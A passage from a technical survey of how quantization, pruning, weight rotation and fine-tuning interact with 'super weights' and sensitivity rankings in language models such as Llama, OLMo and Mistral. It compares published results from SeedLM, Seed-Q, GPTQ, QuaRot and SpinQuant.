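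| Model | Unrounded | Rounded | Rounded, massive activation restored | Increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10.12 | 10.79 | 10.23 | 84% |
| OLMo 7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 | 76% |
| Llama 7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 | 60% |
| Llama 13B | 5.09 | 5.20 | 5.15 | 45% |
| Llama 30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 | 9% |

A single value in each activation matrix thus accounts for most of the rounding damage in the OLMo models but very little in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B. The last two percentages are rough because they come from differences of 0.01. Yu and colleagues suspect that Mistral's normalisation gains shrink the massive activation before it reaches the layers that round it. SmoothQuant, which rescales every activation channel, did slightly better than this correction on the three older Llama models.

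### One column with 30 percent of the damage

Ren and colleagues show more directly how much harm rounding a few weights can do. Their method builds on SeedLM, which cuts each matrix into blocks of eight weights and approximates every block with a short pseudo-random pattern. SeedLM stores only a few coefficients and the seed that generates the pattern, and it uses the same number of bits for every block.

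At 4 bits per weight, SeedLM raised the loss of Llama-2-7B by 0.067. A single down-projection column containing a super weight caused 0.020 of that increase, or 30 percent, although its 4,096 weights are only about one in 1.6 million of those SeedLM compressed. With round-to-nearest, the same column caused 0.008 of a 0.055 increase, or about 15 percent.

Ren and colleagues explain that SeedLM reproduces the super weight but spreads part of its value onto neighbours that should be close to zero. They say a very large activation then amplifies those errors. All 4,096 weights in the column multiply the same intermediate value, which is enormous at the sink token, so an equal error in any of them shifts an output coordinate equally. Deletion singles out the super weight, but the model may be sensitive to changes anywhere in the column, and a uniform bound on weight changes permits them.

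Seed-Q, a quantization method, stores four weight-matrix columns per model at 16 bits, which adds only 0.00003 bits per weight for Llama-2-7B. It selects these columns without using any text. A column qualifies if its largest weight is at least 1,000 times its median weight, or if its estimated activation is at least 100 times the average for the matrix. Using the first rule alone was enough to find the known super-weight positions in three Llama models.

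These four columns reduced Seed-Q's remaining damage by only 6 percent, because Seed-Q already gives more bits to blocks it identifies as sensitive. The damage a column causes therefore depends on how a method treats the rest of the matrix.

### How compression methods rank weights

Seed-Q and most other modern methods need a score that predicts which errors will matter. *Optimal Brain Damage*, the early pruning paper by Le Cun and colleagues, used ½·h·w², the second-order estimate of the harm from deleting a weight w with curvature h. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Hassibi and Stork introduced in 1992, also takes account of how weights interact:

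score = w² / (2·[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ)

Here [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian. The formula estimates how much the loss rises when a weight is removed and the other weights move to compensate. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1, their cross term is 0.9, and the first weight has a value of 1. Deleting the first weight raises the loss by 0.5 if the second stays fixed, but by only 0.095 if the second moves by 0.9. An ordinary online update doesn't include this compensation, so the score can underestimate the harm from changing a weight.

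Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to rounding in *GPTQ*. Their method estimates the curvature from each layer's inputs on sample text, then rounds the weights in stages, adjusting the unrounded ones to offset the errors so far. A weight can therefore end up more than half a rounding step from its original value, even though the layer's output changes less than with simple rounding. They reported little loss of accuracy at 3 and 4 bits. Current methods build on this approach, and *G²PTQ* (2026) extends it with gradient information. SpQR (2024) stores a small set of sensitive outliers at higher precision.

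Curvature is expensive to compute, so SqueezeLLM, also from 2024, uses the Fisher information instead. For each weight, this is the average of the squared gradient over many texts:

F = average of g², with an estimated rise in loss of ½ · Σ F·δ²

Squaring before averaging prevents gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. If a weight's gradient is 1 on half of the texts and −1 on the other half, its average gradient is zero but its Fisher information is 1. A small change to this weight would affect the loss on every text, though neither direction of change would reduce it on all of them.

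Since a weight's gradient combines its input with the slope of the loss at its output, Ren and colleagues approximate the Fisher information of the weight in row r and column c as the product of two averages:

F ≈ (average squared slope at output r) × (average squared input at c)

AWQ, a third method from 2024, uses only the second factor. It scales up the weights of input channels with large activations before rounding, which reduces the relative size of the rounding error. This takes little compute because it needs no gradients, but it does not account for how much the loss depends on each output, and so misses the damping of gradients at the sink token.

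The rankings measure the effects of different changes:

| Score | Formula | Change it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½·h·w² | deletion, with all other weights fixed |
| Optimal Brain Surgeon | w² / (2·[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) | deletion, after the other weights compensate |
| Fisher information | average of g² | an error of fixed size, judged by the loss |
| Activation size | average of x² | an error of fixed size, judged by the layer's output |
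| Weight-adjusted gradient | −w·g | a small proportional change |

Fisher information and activation size are the only scores that ignore a weight's own value, so they correspond most closely to a limit of ε on every weight. The two scores that contain w² rank a weight near zero low, even if it multiplies a very large input.

### How much better than random?

A good ranking should show which weights to store more precisely. To test this, Datta and colleagues divided each matrix into groups of 128 columns, kept 5 or 10 percent of the groups at 16 bits, and rounded the rest to 4 bits. The table shows the percentage of programming problems each model solved on its first attempt, averaged over the 5 and 10 percent settings and two versions of the HumanEval benchmark.

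| How the protected groups were chosen | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.2 | 52.3 |
| By weight magnitude | 29.7 | 52.7 |
| By Optimal Brain Surgeon | 34.8 | 52.4 |
| By weight-adjusted gradients | 35.2 | 53.3 |
| By the last two combined | 36.1 | 53.6 |

Choosing groups by magnitude did hardly better than choosing them at random on either model. On LLaMA3.2-3B, scores based on curvature or gradients gained more than five points, but the difference between the two was well within the variation across three runs. On Gemma3-12B, all five choices came within 1.4 points of each other. Choosing the right groups seems to matter less there, though the experiment can't show whether this is because of the model's size, its training or the task.

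Ren and colleagues compared methods at the same storage cost of 4 bits per weight. These are perplexities on WikiText-2:

| Model | Unrounded | SeedLM | AWQ | Seed-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.5 | 5.85 | 5.8 | 5.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.9 | 5.18 | 5.1 | 5.06 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.1 | 7.17 | 7.1 | 6.92 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 6.32 | not reported | 5.96 |

Treating blocks according to their estimated sensitivity removed between 23 and 42 percent of the loss that SeedLM had added. The comparison with AWQ is less certain because the AWQ figures come from earlier publications and have only one decimal place. The SeedLM figures come from the team's reimplementation, which had higher perplexity than the original paper reported.

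### How concentrated sensitivity is

Ren and colleagues also computed the Fisher information of every compressed weight in Llama-2-7B, using 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from WikiText-2, and averaged it over blocks of eight weights. The most sensitive 0.01 percent of blocks held 59 percent of the total, and the most sensitive 1 percent held 72 percent. The least sensitive 30 percent held 1.7 percent. The most sensitive 1 percent of blocks in the down projections held 42 percent of the model's total.

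If every weight received an independent error of the same typical size, that 0.01 percent of blocks would account for 59 percent of the rise in loss predicted by the Fisher formula. Those blocks contain about 650,000 weights, far more than the handful of super weights in any model. Protecting all 650,000 would still leave 41 percent of the predicted rise.

When Ren and colleagues distributed bits according to the measured Fisher information, the excess loss on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.067 to 0.032. Seed-Q's estimate, which uses no text, achieved most of this reduction, lowering the excess loss to 0.041 before the team added the four exact columns.

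But the Fisher information worked better for comparing weights within a matrix than for comparing matrices. Using it to set the number of bits for each matrix as well raised the excess loss by 5 percent. A limit on weight changes based on the Fisher information could have the same problem if it used one scale for the whole model.

The estimates also assume that the damage from different blocks adds up. Ren and colleagues tested a similar prediction on five allocations for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. The prediction was based on the measured damage from each level of compression, and the actual loss was 6 to 24 percent lower than predicted. On Qwen2.5-7B, where most blocks received a different number of bits than before, the prediction understated the damage. Interactions between weights can thus make a joint change safer or more harmful than the separate scores suggest.

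### Weight-adjusted gradients and a wider group of critical weights

Datta and colleagues also looked for critical weights by deleting some and testing the model. They trained models on programming, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning, scored every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices by its weight-adjusted gradient, and set those with the most extreme scores to zero. In LLaMA3.2-3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought most test scores close to zero. Deleting the same number of weights selected by size alone or gradient alone did not consistently have this effect.

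The damage took several forms. After losing 8,000 weights, Qwen3-4B answered a question about dividing $20 among Greg and his three siblings by repeating "Greg" endlessly. Losing a different set of 8,000 weights left its writing fluent, but the model divided the money by three instead of four. A check for broken text alone would miss the second failure.

Most of the selected weights were in the last layers, whereas most known super weights are near the start of a model. One possible reason is that a massive activation dampens the gradients around it, which would lower the score of the super weight that produces it. The paper doesn't report whether the 1,500 weights in LLaMA3.2-3B include any super weights. If they do, one or two super weights might account for much of the collapse, so the result doesn't prove that the other weights are critical.

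The theory behind the score can't explain the collapse either, because it applies to small proportional changes and deletion reduces a weight by 100 percent. The first-order formula predicts that deleting a weight changes the loss by −w·g, which is its weight-adjusted gradient. Deleting weights with strongly positive scores should therefore raise the loss, and deleting those with strongly negative scores should lower it. In the experiments, both deletions made the models collapse, so the score found important weights but predicted the wrong direction of change for those with negative scores.

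### Why exact super weights don't rescue a low-rank matrix

Low-rank approximation also compresses a matrix, but it distributes errors very differently from rounding. The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and truncation keeps the strongest r of them. The result has the smallest total squared error of any matrix of rank r. Errors in all weights count equally toward this total, so the error in one critical weight among 45 million contributes almost nothing to it.

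Zagitov and colleagues applied truncation to the down projection matrix in Llama 2 7B that contains the known super weight. They needed a rank of at least 1,500, out of a full rank of 4,096, to recover the super weight alone, and nearly the full rank to recover a larger set of critical weights. They identified the larger set with HASSLE-free, a method that keeps some weights exact and approximates the rest. It restored 95 percent of the layer's original activation.

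Zagitov and colleagues then repeated the test on a down projection in layer 17, which has no known super weight. Large weights were restored gradually as the rank rose, but many weights with both a high magnitude and a large input remained wrong until the rank was nearly full. They conclude that restoring a super weight is necessary but not sufficient to recover a layer's activations.

In a more direct test, they stored either one millionth or half a millionth of each matrix's weights exactly and compressed the rest with a tensor train, a related method that splits a matrix into a chain of small factors. In Llama 2 7B, that is between 8 and 45 weights per matrix. Keeping these weights exact greatly improved GPT-J but made almost no difference to Llama 2 7B. However, the paper's standard procedure for Llama compresses only layers 16 to 23, and the known super weight is in layer 1. If the test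 followed that procedure, it shows that a few exact weights can't repair those later layers, but it doesn't show what restoring the super weight in layer 1 would do.

Low-rank approximation did far more harm than rounding for the same saving in storage. Shrinking GPT-J's weights by about 17 percent with a combination of two low-rank methods raised perplexity on C4 from 11.7 to about 19, while the same reduction with round-to-nearest caused no visible increase. In Llama 2 7B, approximating one of the earliest layers sometimes did more damage than removing it. A method that keeps the total error small can therefore do more harm than one that strictly limits the error in each weight, if the first method makes large errors in important weights.

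### How far the rankings agree

Different methods tend to single out the most extreme weights. Yu and colleagues found that AWQ had scaled up the super weight in Llama-7B by a factor of 12, although it was not designed to find super weights. SqueezeLLM keeps the top 0.05 percent of outlier values at 16 bits, which is more than three million weights in a model with seven billion. This set always included the super weights. The weights that HASSLE-free selected in Llama 2 7B were mostly in the same columns as the super weight and other known outliers.

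Below these extremes, agreement is weak. The tenth of blocks that Seed-Q ranked most sensitive held 80 percent as much Fisher information as the true top tenth, but the two groups shared only 16 to 24 percent of their blocks. Seed-Q found the few blocks with very high scores but misranked many of the others.

Seed-Q's errors at the bottom of the ranking were more serious. Seed-Q estimates the size of an input from the normalisation gain, assuming that a small gain means a small input. But Llama-2-7B has small gains at some coordinates with massive activations, so the normalised inputs there can still be large. Half of the up-projection blocks that Seed-Q ranked in the lowest 3 percent were among the most sensitive tenth in the model. Random selection would have picked 6 percent from that tenth. Ren and colleagues solved this by raising the lowest scores to a common minimum, so that no block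 was treated as completely unimportant.

The choice of text matters too, though the evidence is limited. When Ren and colleagues measured the damage from each level of compression on the training part of WikiText-2 instead of the test part, only 1.3 percent of the blocks in Llama-3-8B received a different number of bits. Both parts consist of Wikipedia articles, so the result is weak evidence of how text on other subjects would affect the allocation.

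Datta and colleagues compared more varied tasks. In all three of their models, the average weight-adjusted gradient was largest in the middle layers for programming and mathematics, but in the early layers for common-sense reasoning. They didn't report how many individual weights the tasks had in common. A developer can probably locate super weights once, before release, because the spikes that reveal them appear on almost any text. Developers may need to recompute gradient-based rankings when they train a model on a new kind of text.

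## Rotating or rescaling weights changes which ones are sensitive

All of these rankings score the individual numbers in a model's file, but two files can hold very different numbers and still compute the same function. If a vector x enters a weight matrix W, then for any invertible matrix P

(xP)(P⁻¹W) = xW

A developer can therefore transform a layer's inputs, apply the inverse transformation to its weights and get the same output. Compression researchers use this to make outliers easier to round. FlatQuant, one of the methods in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), learns a separate transformation for each layer. Most other methods rescale or rotate the coordinates.

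### Moving scale from activations to weights

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, found activation outliers about 100 times larger than most other values, always in the same channels. If a whole activation matrix shares one 8-bit grid, an ordinary channel then gets only two or three of its 256 levels. SmoothQuant divides each channel j by a factor sⱼ and multiplies the weights that read the channel by the same factor:

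sⱼ = (largest |xⱼ|)^α / (largest |wⱼ|)^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, the usual setting, each channel's largest input and largest weight become equal. The developer can build the division into the preceding step, so it adds no work at run time. In a Llama-type model, *SmoothQuant+* (2023) builds it into the RMSNorm gains.

Simple 8-bit rounding of weights and activations lowered the average accuracy of Meta's OPT-175B from 66.9 to 35.5 percent. With SmoothQuant, accuracy was 66.5 percent.

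Rescaling can change how much a small error in a weight affects the output, but it doesn't change the effect of deleting the weight. For example, a linear unit with inputs of 1,000 and 1 and weights of 0.8 and 0.01 outputs 800.01. SmoothQuant's formula gives scaling factors of about 35.4 and 10. Dividing the inputs by these factors and multiplying the weights by them gives inputs of 28.3 and 0.1 and weights of 28.3 and 0.1, so the output is still 800.01. Adding ε to the first weight now changes the output by 28.3ε instead of 1,000ε, but deleting that weight still removes 800, because the product of weight and input is unchanged. Rescaling alone therefore can't make a super weight safe to delete.

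The sensitivity to small changes moves to the preceding step. The gain for the first channel is now 35.4 times smaller and feeds a weight 35.4 times larger, so adding ε to the gain changes the output 35.4 times as much as before.

*DFRot* (2024) similarly criticises rescaling for only moving outliers from activations to weights. *ReSpinQuant* (2026) adds that rescaling can stretch or shrink the existing axes but not mix them, and that it often fails to suppress outliers enough at very low precision.

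### Rotating the residual stream

A rotation mixes a vector's coordinates without changing its length. It can be written as a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns swapped. Reflections also satisfy this condition, and quantization methods use both. *SliceGPT* (2024) proved that a developer can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing the model's output, and *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied this result to quantization.

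Normalisation is the main obstacle. The RMSNorm divisor depends only on the vector's length, so it is the same for a rotated vector. The learned gains don't carry over, because each one multiplies a particular coordinate, and after a rotation that coordinate's value is spread over many others. The procedure therefore removes the gains first:

1. Multiply each gain into the weights that read its coordinate, then set the gain to 1.
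2. Multiply the table of starting vectors by Q, along with every matrix that writes to the residual stream. The stream now holds xQ instead of x.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Qᵀ. Since (xQ)(QᵀW) = xW, the queries, keys, values and gate inputs are the same as before.

Softmax and Swish receive the same numbers as in the original model, so they need no adjustment. Models with LayerNorm need one more step. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the average singles out one direction of the vector, so SliceGPT moves that subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

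The developer makes all these changes once, before using the model. The input to the down projection lies inside the feed-forward block, after the gating step, so QuaRot rotates it separately as the model runs and builds the reverse rotation into the down projection. For this rotation, QuaRot uses a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1/√n or −1/√n for n coordinates. Computers can multiply by such a matrix quickly.

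The down projection is then rotated on both its input and output sides. In Llama-7B, this matrix has 4,096 × 11,008 weights, so a single weight of 0.8 contributes about 0.00012 to each of the 45 million entries in the rotated matrix. The entry at the published position of the model's super weight is no longer special in the rotated file.

### What happens to outliers and rounding losses

*SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) measured outliers in Llama 2 7B by kurtosis, which is 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values are extreme. Before rotation, the kurtosis of the activations exceeded 200 in many layers. After a random rotation, it was about 3 in all of them.

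Rotation mixes the coordinates within each token's vector but doesn't mix tokens. A Hadamard rotation spreads the two massive activations at the first token of Llama 2 7B over all 4,096 coordinates. Together they add about ±64 or ±16 to each coordinate. No single coordinate then stands out, but the token still does, because rotation doesn't change the length of its vector.

Rounding losses fall sharply as well. Ashkboos and colleagues report these perplexities on WikiText-2 with weights and activations at 4 bits:

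| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrounded | 5.47 | 4.88 | 3.32 |
| SmoothQuant, round-to-nearest | 83.12 | 35.88 | not reported |
| QuaRot, round-to-nearest | 8.37 | not reported | 4.14 |
| QuaRot, GPTQ | 6.10 | 5.40 | 3.79 |

The paper's main comparison is between SmoothQuant and QuaRot plus GPTQ, which overstates the benefit of rotation because GPTQ also helps. When both methods use round-to-nearest, the 7B model's perplexity is still about ten times lower with rotation.

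The choice of rotation matters too. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations of Llama 2 7B, and the best gave an average accuracy 13 points higher than the worst. Their method, SpinQuant, therefore learns its rotations from 800 text samples, leaving the original weights fixed. At 4 bits it reached 64.0 percent on eight reasoning tests, against 66.9 percent for the unrounded model. The paper's largest reported gain over random Hadamard rotations, 16.2 points on Mistral 7B, is doubtful because both scores for the random version are identical to a different method's scores in the table row above, which suggests a copying error. On two Llama 3 models, the gain was about 2 points.

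A rotation that works well for quantizing weights may not work well for activations. Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman (2025), in *OptRot*, learned rotations that shrink the largest weights. These rotations beat SpinQuant when only the weights were quantized, but did worse when activations were also quantized to 4 bits.

In more recent work, rotation still helps but is not a complete solution. *SQuAT* (2026) trains models to tolerate rounding, yet even with that training, leaving out rotations raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B by 0.42 to 1.65. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that, with a full-width rotation, a model with rounded activations lost 6.2 points of accuracy on trivia questions. With a rotation that mixed coordinates only within blocks of 512, it lost 12.4 points. The 6.2-point loss is from the most favourable of three random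 rotations.

When one value dominates a token's vector at the input to the down projection, a Hadamard rotation turns it into many values of similar size, some positive and some negative. The quantization grid points in the gap around zero then go unused. *SignRot* (2026) flips signs so that these values all fall on the same side of zero.

### The two weights after a 45-degree rotation

The linear unit from the SmoothQuant example can also be rotated. Turning its inputs and weights by the same 45 degrees replaces each pair (a, b) with ((a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2):

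| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,000 and 1 | 707.8 and −706.4 |
| Weights | 0.8 and 0.01 | 0.573 and −0.559 |
| Output | 800.01 | 800.01 |
| Size of the effect of adding ε to one weight | 1,000ε or ε | 707.8ε or 706.4ε |
| Loss of output from deleting one weight | 800 or 0.01 | 405.4 or 394.6 |
| Typical effect of random changes of size ε to both weights | about 1,000ε | about 1,000ε |
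| Worst case when both weights change by at most ε | 1,001ε | about 1,414ε |

One weight accounts for nearly all of the original unit's output. After rotation, the two weights are about equally sensitive on every test, and deleting either one removes about half of the output.

The last two rows differ because they depend on different properties of the inputs. If each weight moves up or down by ε at random, the typical effect is ε times the length of the input vector, √(1,000² + 1²), and rotation preserves length. The worst case is ε times the sum of the input sizes, which rotation can change. Spreading the inputs evenly therefore makes each weight less critical while increasing the harm that coordinated changes can do. (With thousands of inputs, the increase can be far larger.)

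The same sum limits how well a rotation can shrink an outlier. *Pushing the Limits of Block Rotations in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves that after a Hadamard rotation of n coordinates, no value exceeds the sum of the original sizes divided by √n. In this example, the larger rotated input reaches that limit, which is 1,001/√2, or 707.8. If the original values are already similar in size, the limit is high enough for a rotation to create an outlier, as happens when the rotated inputs are turned back by 45 degrees.

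Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this for pruning in *DenoiseRotator*. They learn rotations that concentrate importance in fewer weights, so that deleting the others does less harm. Removing half the weights of LLaMA3-70B raised perplexity by 3.4 points with the rotations and 8.1 points without them.

Gu and colleagues also claim that rotating a layer's weights leaves their total importance unchanged. They score each weight by multiplying it by its input, squaring the result, and summing over a text sample. With this score, the claim holds for rotations on the layer's output side but not, in general, for rotations on its input side. In the two-weight example, the input-side rotation reduces the total from about 640,000 to 320,000.

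*CurveTQ* (2026) offers evidence from real models that rotation evens out sensitivity. It compares a method that gives more importance to errors in high-curvature weights with one that rotates the matrix and treats all errors equally. On a suite of 34 tasks, a full-width rotation closed the gap to the curvature method on all three models. Rotating in blocks of 256 columns, which takes less compute, still trailed the curvature method by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Weighting errors by curvature after a full rotation added little, though the unrotated curvature method still led by 0.36 in perplexity on Qwen3-4B.

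### Can one weight still break a rotated model?

No published study appears to have deleted single weights from a rotated language model. The closest is *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026), which flipped bits in weights stored as 8-bit integers. Flipping the highest bit moves a weight 128 grid steps toward zero and usually past it, so it changes the weight at least as much as deleting it would.

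In the unrotated Llama-2-7B, flipping that bit in one weight of an early value projection raised perplexity from 5.18 to about 21,800. The weight's input channel had the highest peak of the matrix's 4,096 input channels. Liu and Chen had to alter 12,264 bits in 4,095 weights to reproduce the change in a copy rotated with QuaRot's method.

This count measures how widely the rotation spread one known weakness, but a rotated model could have others. Liu and Chen therefore ran a new search on each version of eight models, using gradients to choose the most damaging bit to flip at each step. The unrotated models exceeded a perplexity of 100 within 2 to 18 flips. With QuaRot's rotation, the three smallest models took 40, 43 and 80 flips, and the other five were still below that perplexity after 100 flips.

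They also developed their own rotation, which mixes the channels with the highest peaks most thoroughly. After 100 flips, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.31 with this rotation, compared with about 181,000 when they applied the same amount of mixing to randomly chosen channels. The protection therefore depends on spreading the outlier channels.

These results make it unlikely that deleting one weight would make the larger rotated models collapse, but they don't rule it out, because the search relied on gradients, which can miss a weight whose deletion does far more harm than its gradient predicts. Someone could settle the question by rotating Llama-7B and measuring perplexity as they delete its weights one at a time, starting with those that have the largest products of weight and input.

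### The same ε in two files

Whether one weight controls a model thus depends on the coordinates in which the weights are expressed. That control is still a real property of the stored file. Memory faults, rounding and deletion all change the numbers in that file, and any limit on how far an online update may move the weights also applies to those numbers.

A uniform bound therefore permits different behaviour before and after a rotation, even with the same ε. In the two-weight example, the worst permitted change to the rotated unit adds ε to the first weight and subtracts ε from the second. This is equivalent to moving the original weight of 0.8 by 1.41ε, which the bound would forbid in the original file. Conversely, adding ε to both original weights is equivalent to moving a single rotated weight by 1.41ε, which the bound would forbid after the rotation.

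The effect of a training step can also depend on the coordinates. Plain gradient descent changes the model's function in the same way after the weights are rotated, because the gradient rotates with them. Adam adjusts the step for each stored number separately, so the same text can lead to different updates in the original and rotated files. (This is also why *From Attention to Activation* (2024) could largely prevent outlier activations by running Adam's calculations in rotated coordinates during training.) A developer who has tested a value of ε on the original file would have to test it again on a rotated or rescaled copy.

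## How fine-tuning changes the sensitive weights

Super weights seem to stay in the same place when a model is fine-tuned. Yu and colleagues checked two instruction-tuned models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and Llama-2-7B-chat, and found the super weights at the same coordinates as in the base models. They compared only the coordinates, so the result doesn't show how much fine-tuning changes the weights' values or how much change a model tolerates. A super weight of 0.8, for example, could change by several percent and still produce the same spike.

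### Training only the selected weights

Subramanian and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a task by changing only its most important weights. They trained OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on 2,251 multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Easy and tested them on 2,376 others. In one series of runs, they trained only the weights they classed as super weights, varying the number from 100 to 8,192. In another, they also trained the eight weights surrounding each super weight in its matrix.

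For comparison, they trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down projections, leaving out the selected ones. They also used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes each original matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)·BA

B and A are narrow matrices, r is their shared inner dimension, and α is a scaling constant. With r = 8, the correction to a 2,048 × 2,048 attention matrix has 32,768 trainable numbers but can change all 4.2 million weights.

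| Weights that training could change | OLMo-1B, accuracy (%) | OLMo-7B, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.65 | 73.3 |
| 100 selected | 25.30 | 26.3 |
| 1,000 selected | about 25 | 26.1 |
| 4,096 selected | 26.30 | 26.1 |
| 8,192 selected | about 25 | about 25 |
| 4,096 selected and their neighbours | 25.59 | 26.1 |
| 4,096 random, in down projections | 64.18 | not tested |
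| LoRA on down projections | 68.77 | not tested |
| LoRA on attention matrices | 66.88 | 77.3 |

Training the selected weights lowered both models' accuracy to chance, whether there were 100 of them or 8,192. The loss on the training questions fell during these runs, while perplexity on held-out text rose steeply. Training the neighbours as well didn't help, and in the largest such run on OLMo-1B the loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92. Training 1,000 selected weights also lowered OLMo-1B's score on Winogrande, a two-choice test, from 61.6 percent to 50.7 percent, close to chance. A LoRA run with 4,096 trainable numbers scored 59.6 percent.

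The comparison between random weights and LoRA is much less certain. The random run used a single seed and scored 64.18 percent, while LoRA on the attention matrices averaged 62.90 percent over ten seeds. The standard deviation across those ten runs was only 0.45 points, so the single LoRA run that scored 66.88 percent probably used different settings. On OLMo-7B, LoRA averaged 66.05 percent over ten seeds, which is lower than the model scored before fine-tuning.

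Subramanian and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning works when it coordinates changes across a whole layer, as LoRA does. But isolation alone can't explain the collapse, because the random weights were just as isolated as the selected ones and training them did no harm.

### How the team chose the weights

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the team selected the weights. The methods section says they ranked all weights by magnitude and kept the largest 10,000 in each model, but the discussion of limitations says the training runs used coordinates from Yu and colleagues' directory. That directory lists only two super weights for OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 to 8,192 positions must have come from elsewhere, most likely the magnitude ranking.

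The two known super weights were probably among them. According to the methods section, the team also used magnitude to choose which OLMo weights to delete in its pruning test, but in the results table it credits Yu and colleagues with those coordinates. Both can be true if the two largest weights in OLMo-1B's down projections are its two super weights.

If so, two weights may have caused the whole collapse in the 100-weight run. Training the other 98 without them would settle this, but the paper reports no such run. The random control may also differ from the selected weights in matrix type. It drew only on down projections, whereas the ranking covered every type of matrix, and only 52 of the 100 largest weights were in down projections.

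### Nearly the same limit, opposite results

Subramanian and colleagues' two runs with 4,096 weights had nearly the same uniform bound on weight changes, although they weren't testing for one. Both runs used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate η of 0.0001. Apart from weight decay, Adam moves a weight by about η per step while its gradient stays steady.

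The step can be larger when gradients change suddenly. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) give the worst case:

largest |Δw| / η = (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

β₁ and β₂ control how slowly old values fade from Adam's running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. With the defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, a step can reach 7.27 times the learning rate. With β₂ = 0.95, which the developers of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 used, the limit is 1.16 times the learning rate.

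A weight's update approaches the worst-case size only under unusual conditions. Miahi and Belilovsky simulated 100,000 gradients close to zero followed by a series of large ones, and the update peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate. They consider this pattern unlikely in ordinary fine-tuning, where about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero gradient at every step. The pattern may be more likely in a model that keeps training after deployment, because some weights could receive almost no gradient until users bring up a new subject.

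Three passes through 2,251 questions in batches of 16 take about 422 steps. At 0.0001 per step, a weight can move about 0.04 in total. The paper doesn't mention a warm-up or a declining learning rate. If the rate had fallen steadily to zero, the total would be about 0.02 in both runs.

Under nearly the same limit, accuracy fell from 60.65 to 26.30 percent in one run and rose to 64.18 percent in the other. Both runs changed 4,096 weights, so the difference comes from which weights they changed. A value of ε that seems safe when tested on random weights may be far too large for others.

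The weights moved less than the limit allowed. Training changed the selected weights by 8.19 percent on average and by 30.89 percent at most. Their mean magnitude was 0.206, so the average movement was roughly 0.017. Ordinary weights in the same model are much smaller, since the selected ones were about 58 times as large as their neighbours. If the random weights moved by a similar distance, many of them changed by several times their original size. The harmless run may therefore have made much larger relative changes than the harmful one.

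### Does the optimiser protect weights with large inputs?

Subramanian and colleagues also argue that optimisers automatically make smaller changes to super weights. In a linear unit, a weight with input x has gradient s·x and curvature k·x², where s and k are the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the unit's output. A second-order optimiser divides the gradient by the curvature:

Δw = −η · s·x / (k·x²) = −η · s / (k·x)

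If a super weight's input is M times the average, the optimiser moves the weight only 1/M as far as a typical weight in the same row. The smaller step exactly offsets the larger input, so the two updates change the output by the same amount.

Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient instead of the curvature, so the factor of 50 cancels and both weights move about equally far. The weight with the larger input then changes the output 50 times as much. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that Adam's steps are more nearly equal but argue that high curvature still limits them, because moving too far raises the loss.

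The paper's own results count against this argument. The runs that collapsed used AdamW at an ordinary learning rate. The paper treats these runs as large changes imposed from outside that override the protection, but the optimiser produced every step. The paper also attributes the collapse to a feedback loop in which large gradients cause large updates, but AdamW prevents this by removing the size of the gradient from the step. A simpler explanation is that a step of the same size has a much larger effect when the weight it changes multiplies a very large input.

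The team tested the theory on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In most layers, the largest inputs averaged 5 to 10 times the mean, and the highest layer average was 52 times the mean. The theory therefore predicts a curvature 25 to 100 times that of an ordinary weight in most layers. To measure the curvature, the team slightly raised and lowered single weights and compared the changes in loss. In a second test, they changed candidate super weights and random weights by 0.0001 and compared how much the loss changed.

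| Candidate super weight compared with a random weight | Mean ratio | Median ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the loss | 2.48 | 0.86 | 74.5 |
| Change in loss after a nudge of 0.0001 | 3.39 | 1.09 | 72 |

At least half of the comparisons found less curvature at the candidate than at the random weight. The nudge test moves every weight by the same small distance, which makes it the closer of the two tests to a uniform bound. The paper reports 3 to 72 times higher sensitivity, but 3 is the mean and 72 is the maximum. In half of the comparisons, the candidate was at most 1.09 times as sensitive as a random weight, and a few very sensitive candidates raise the mean.

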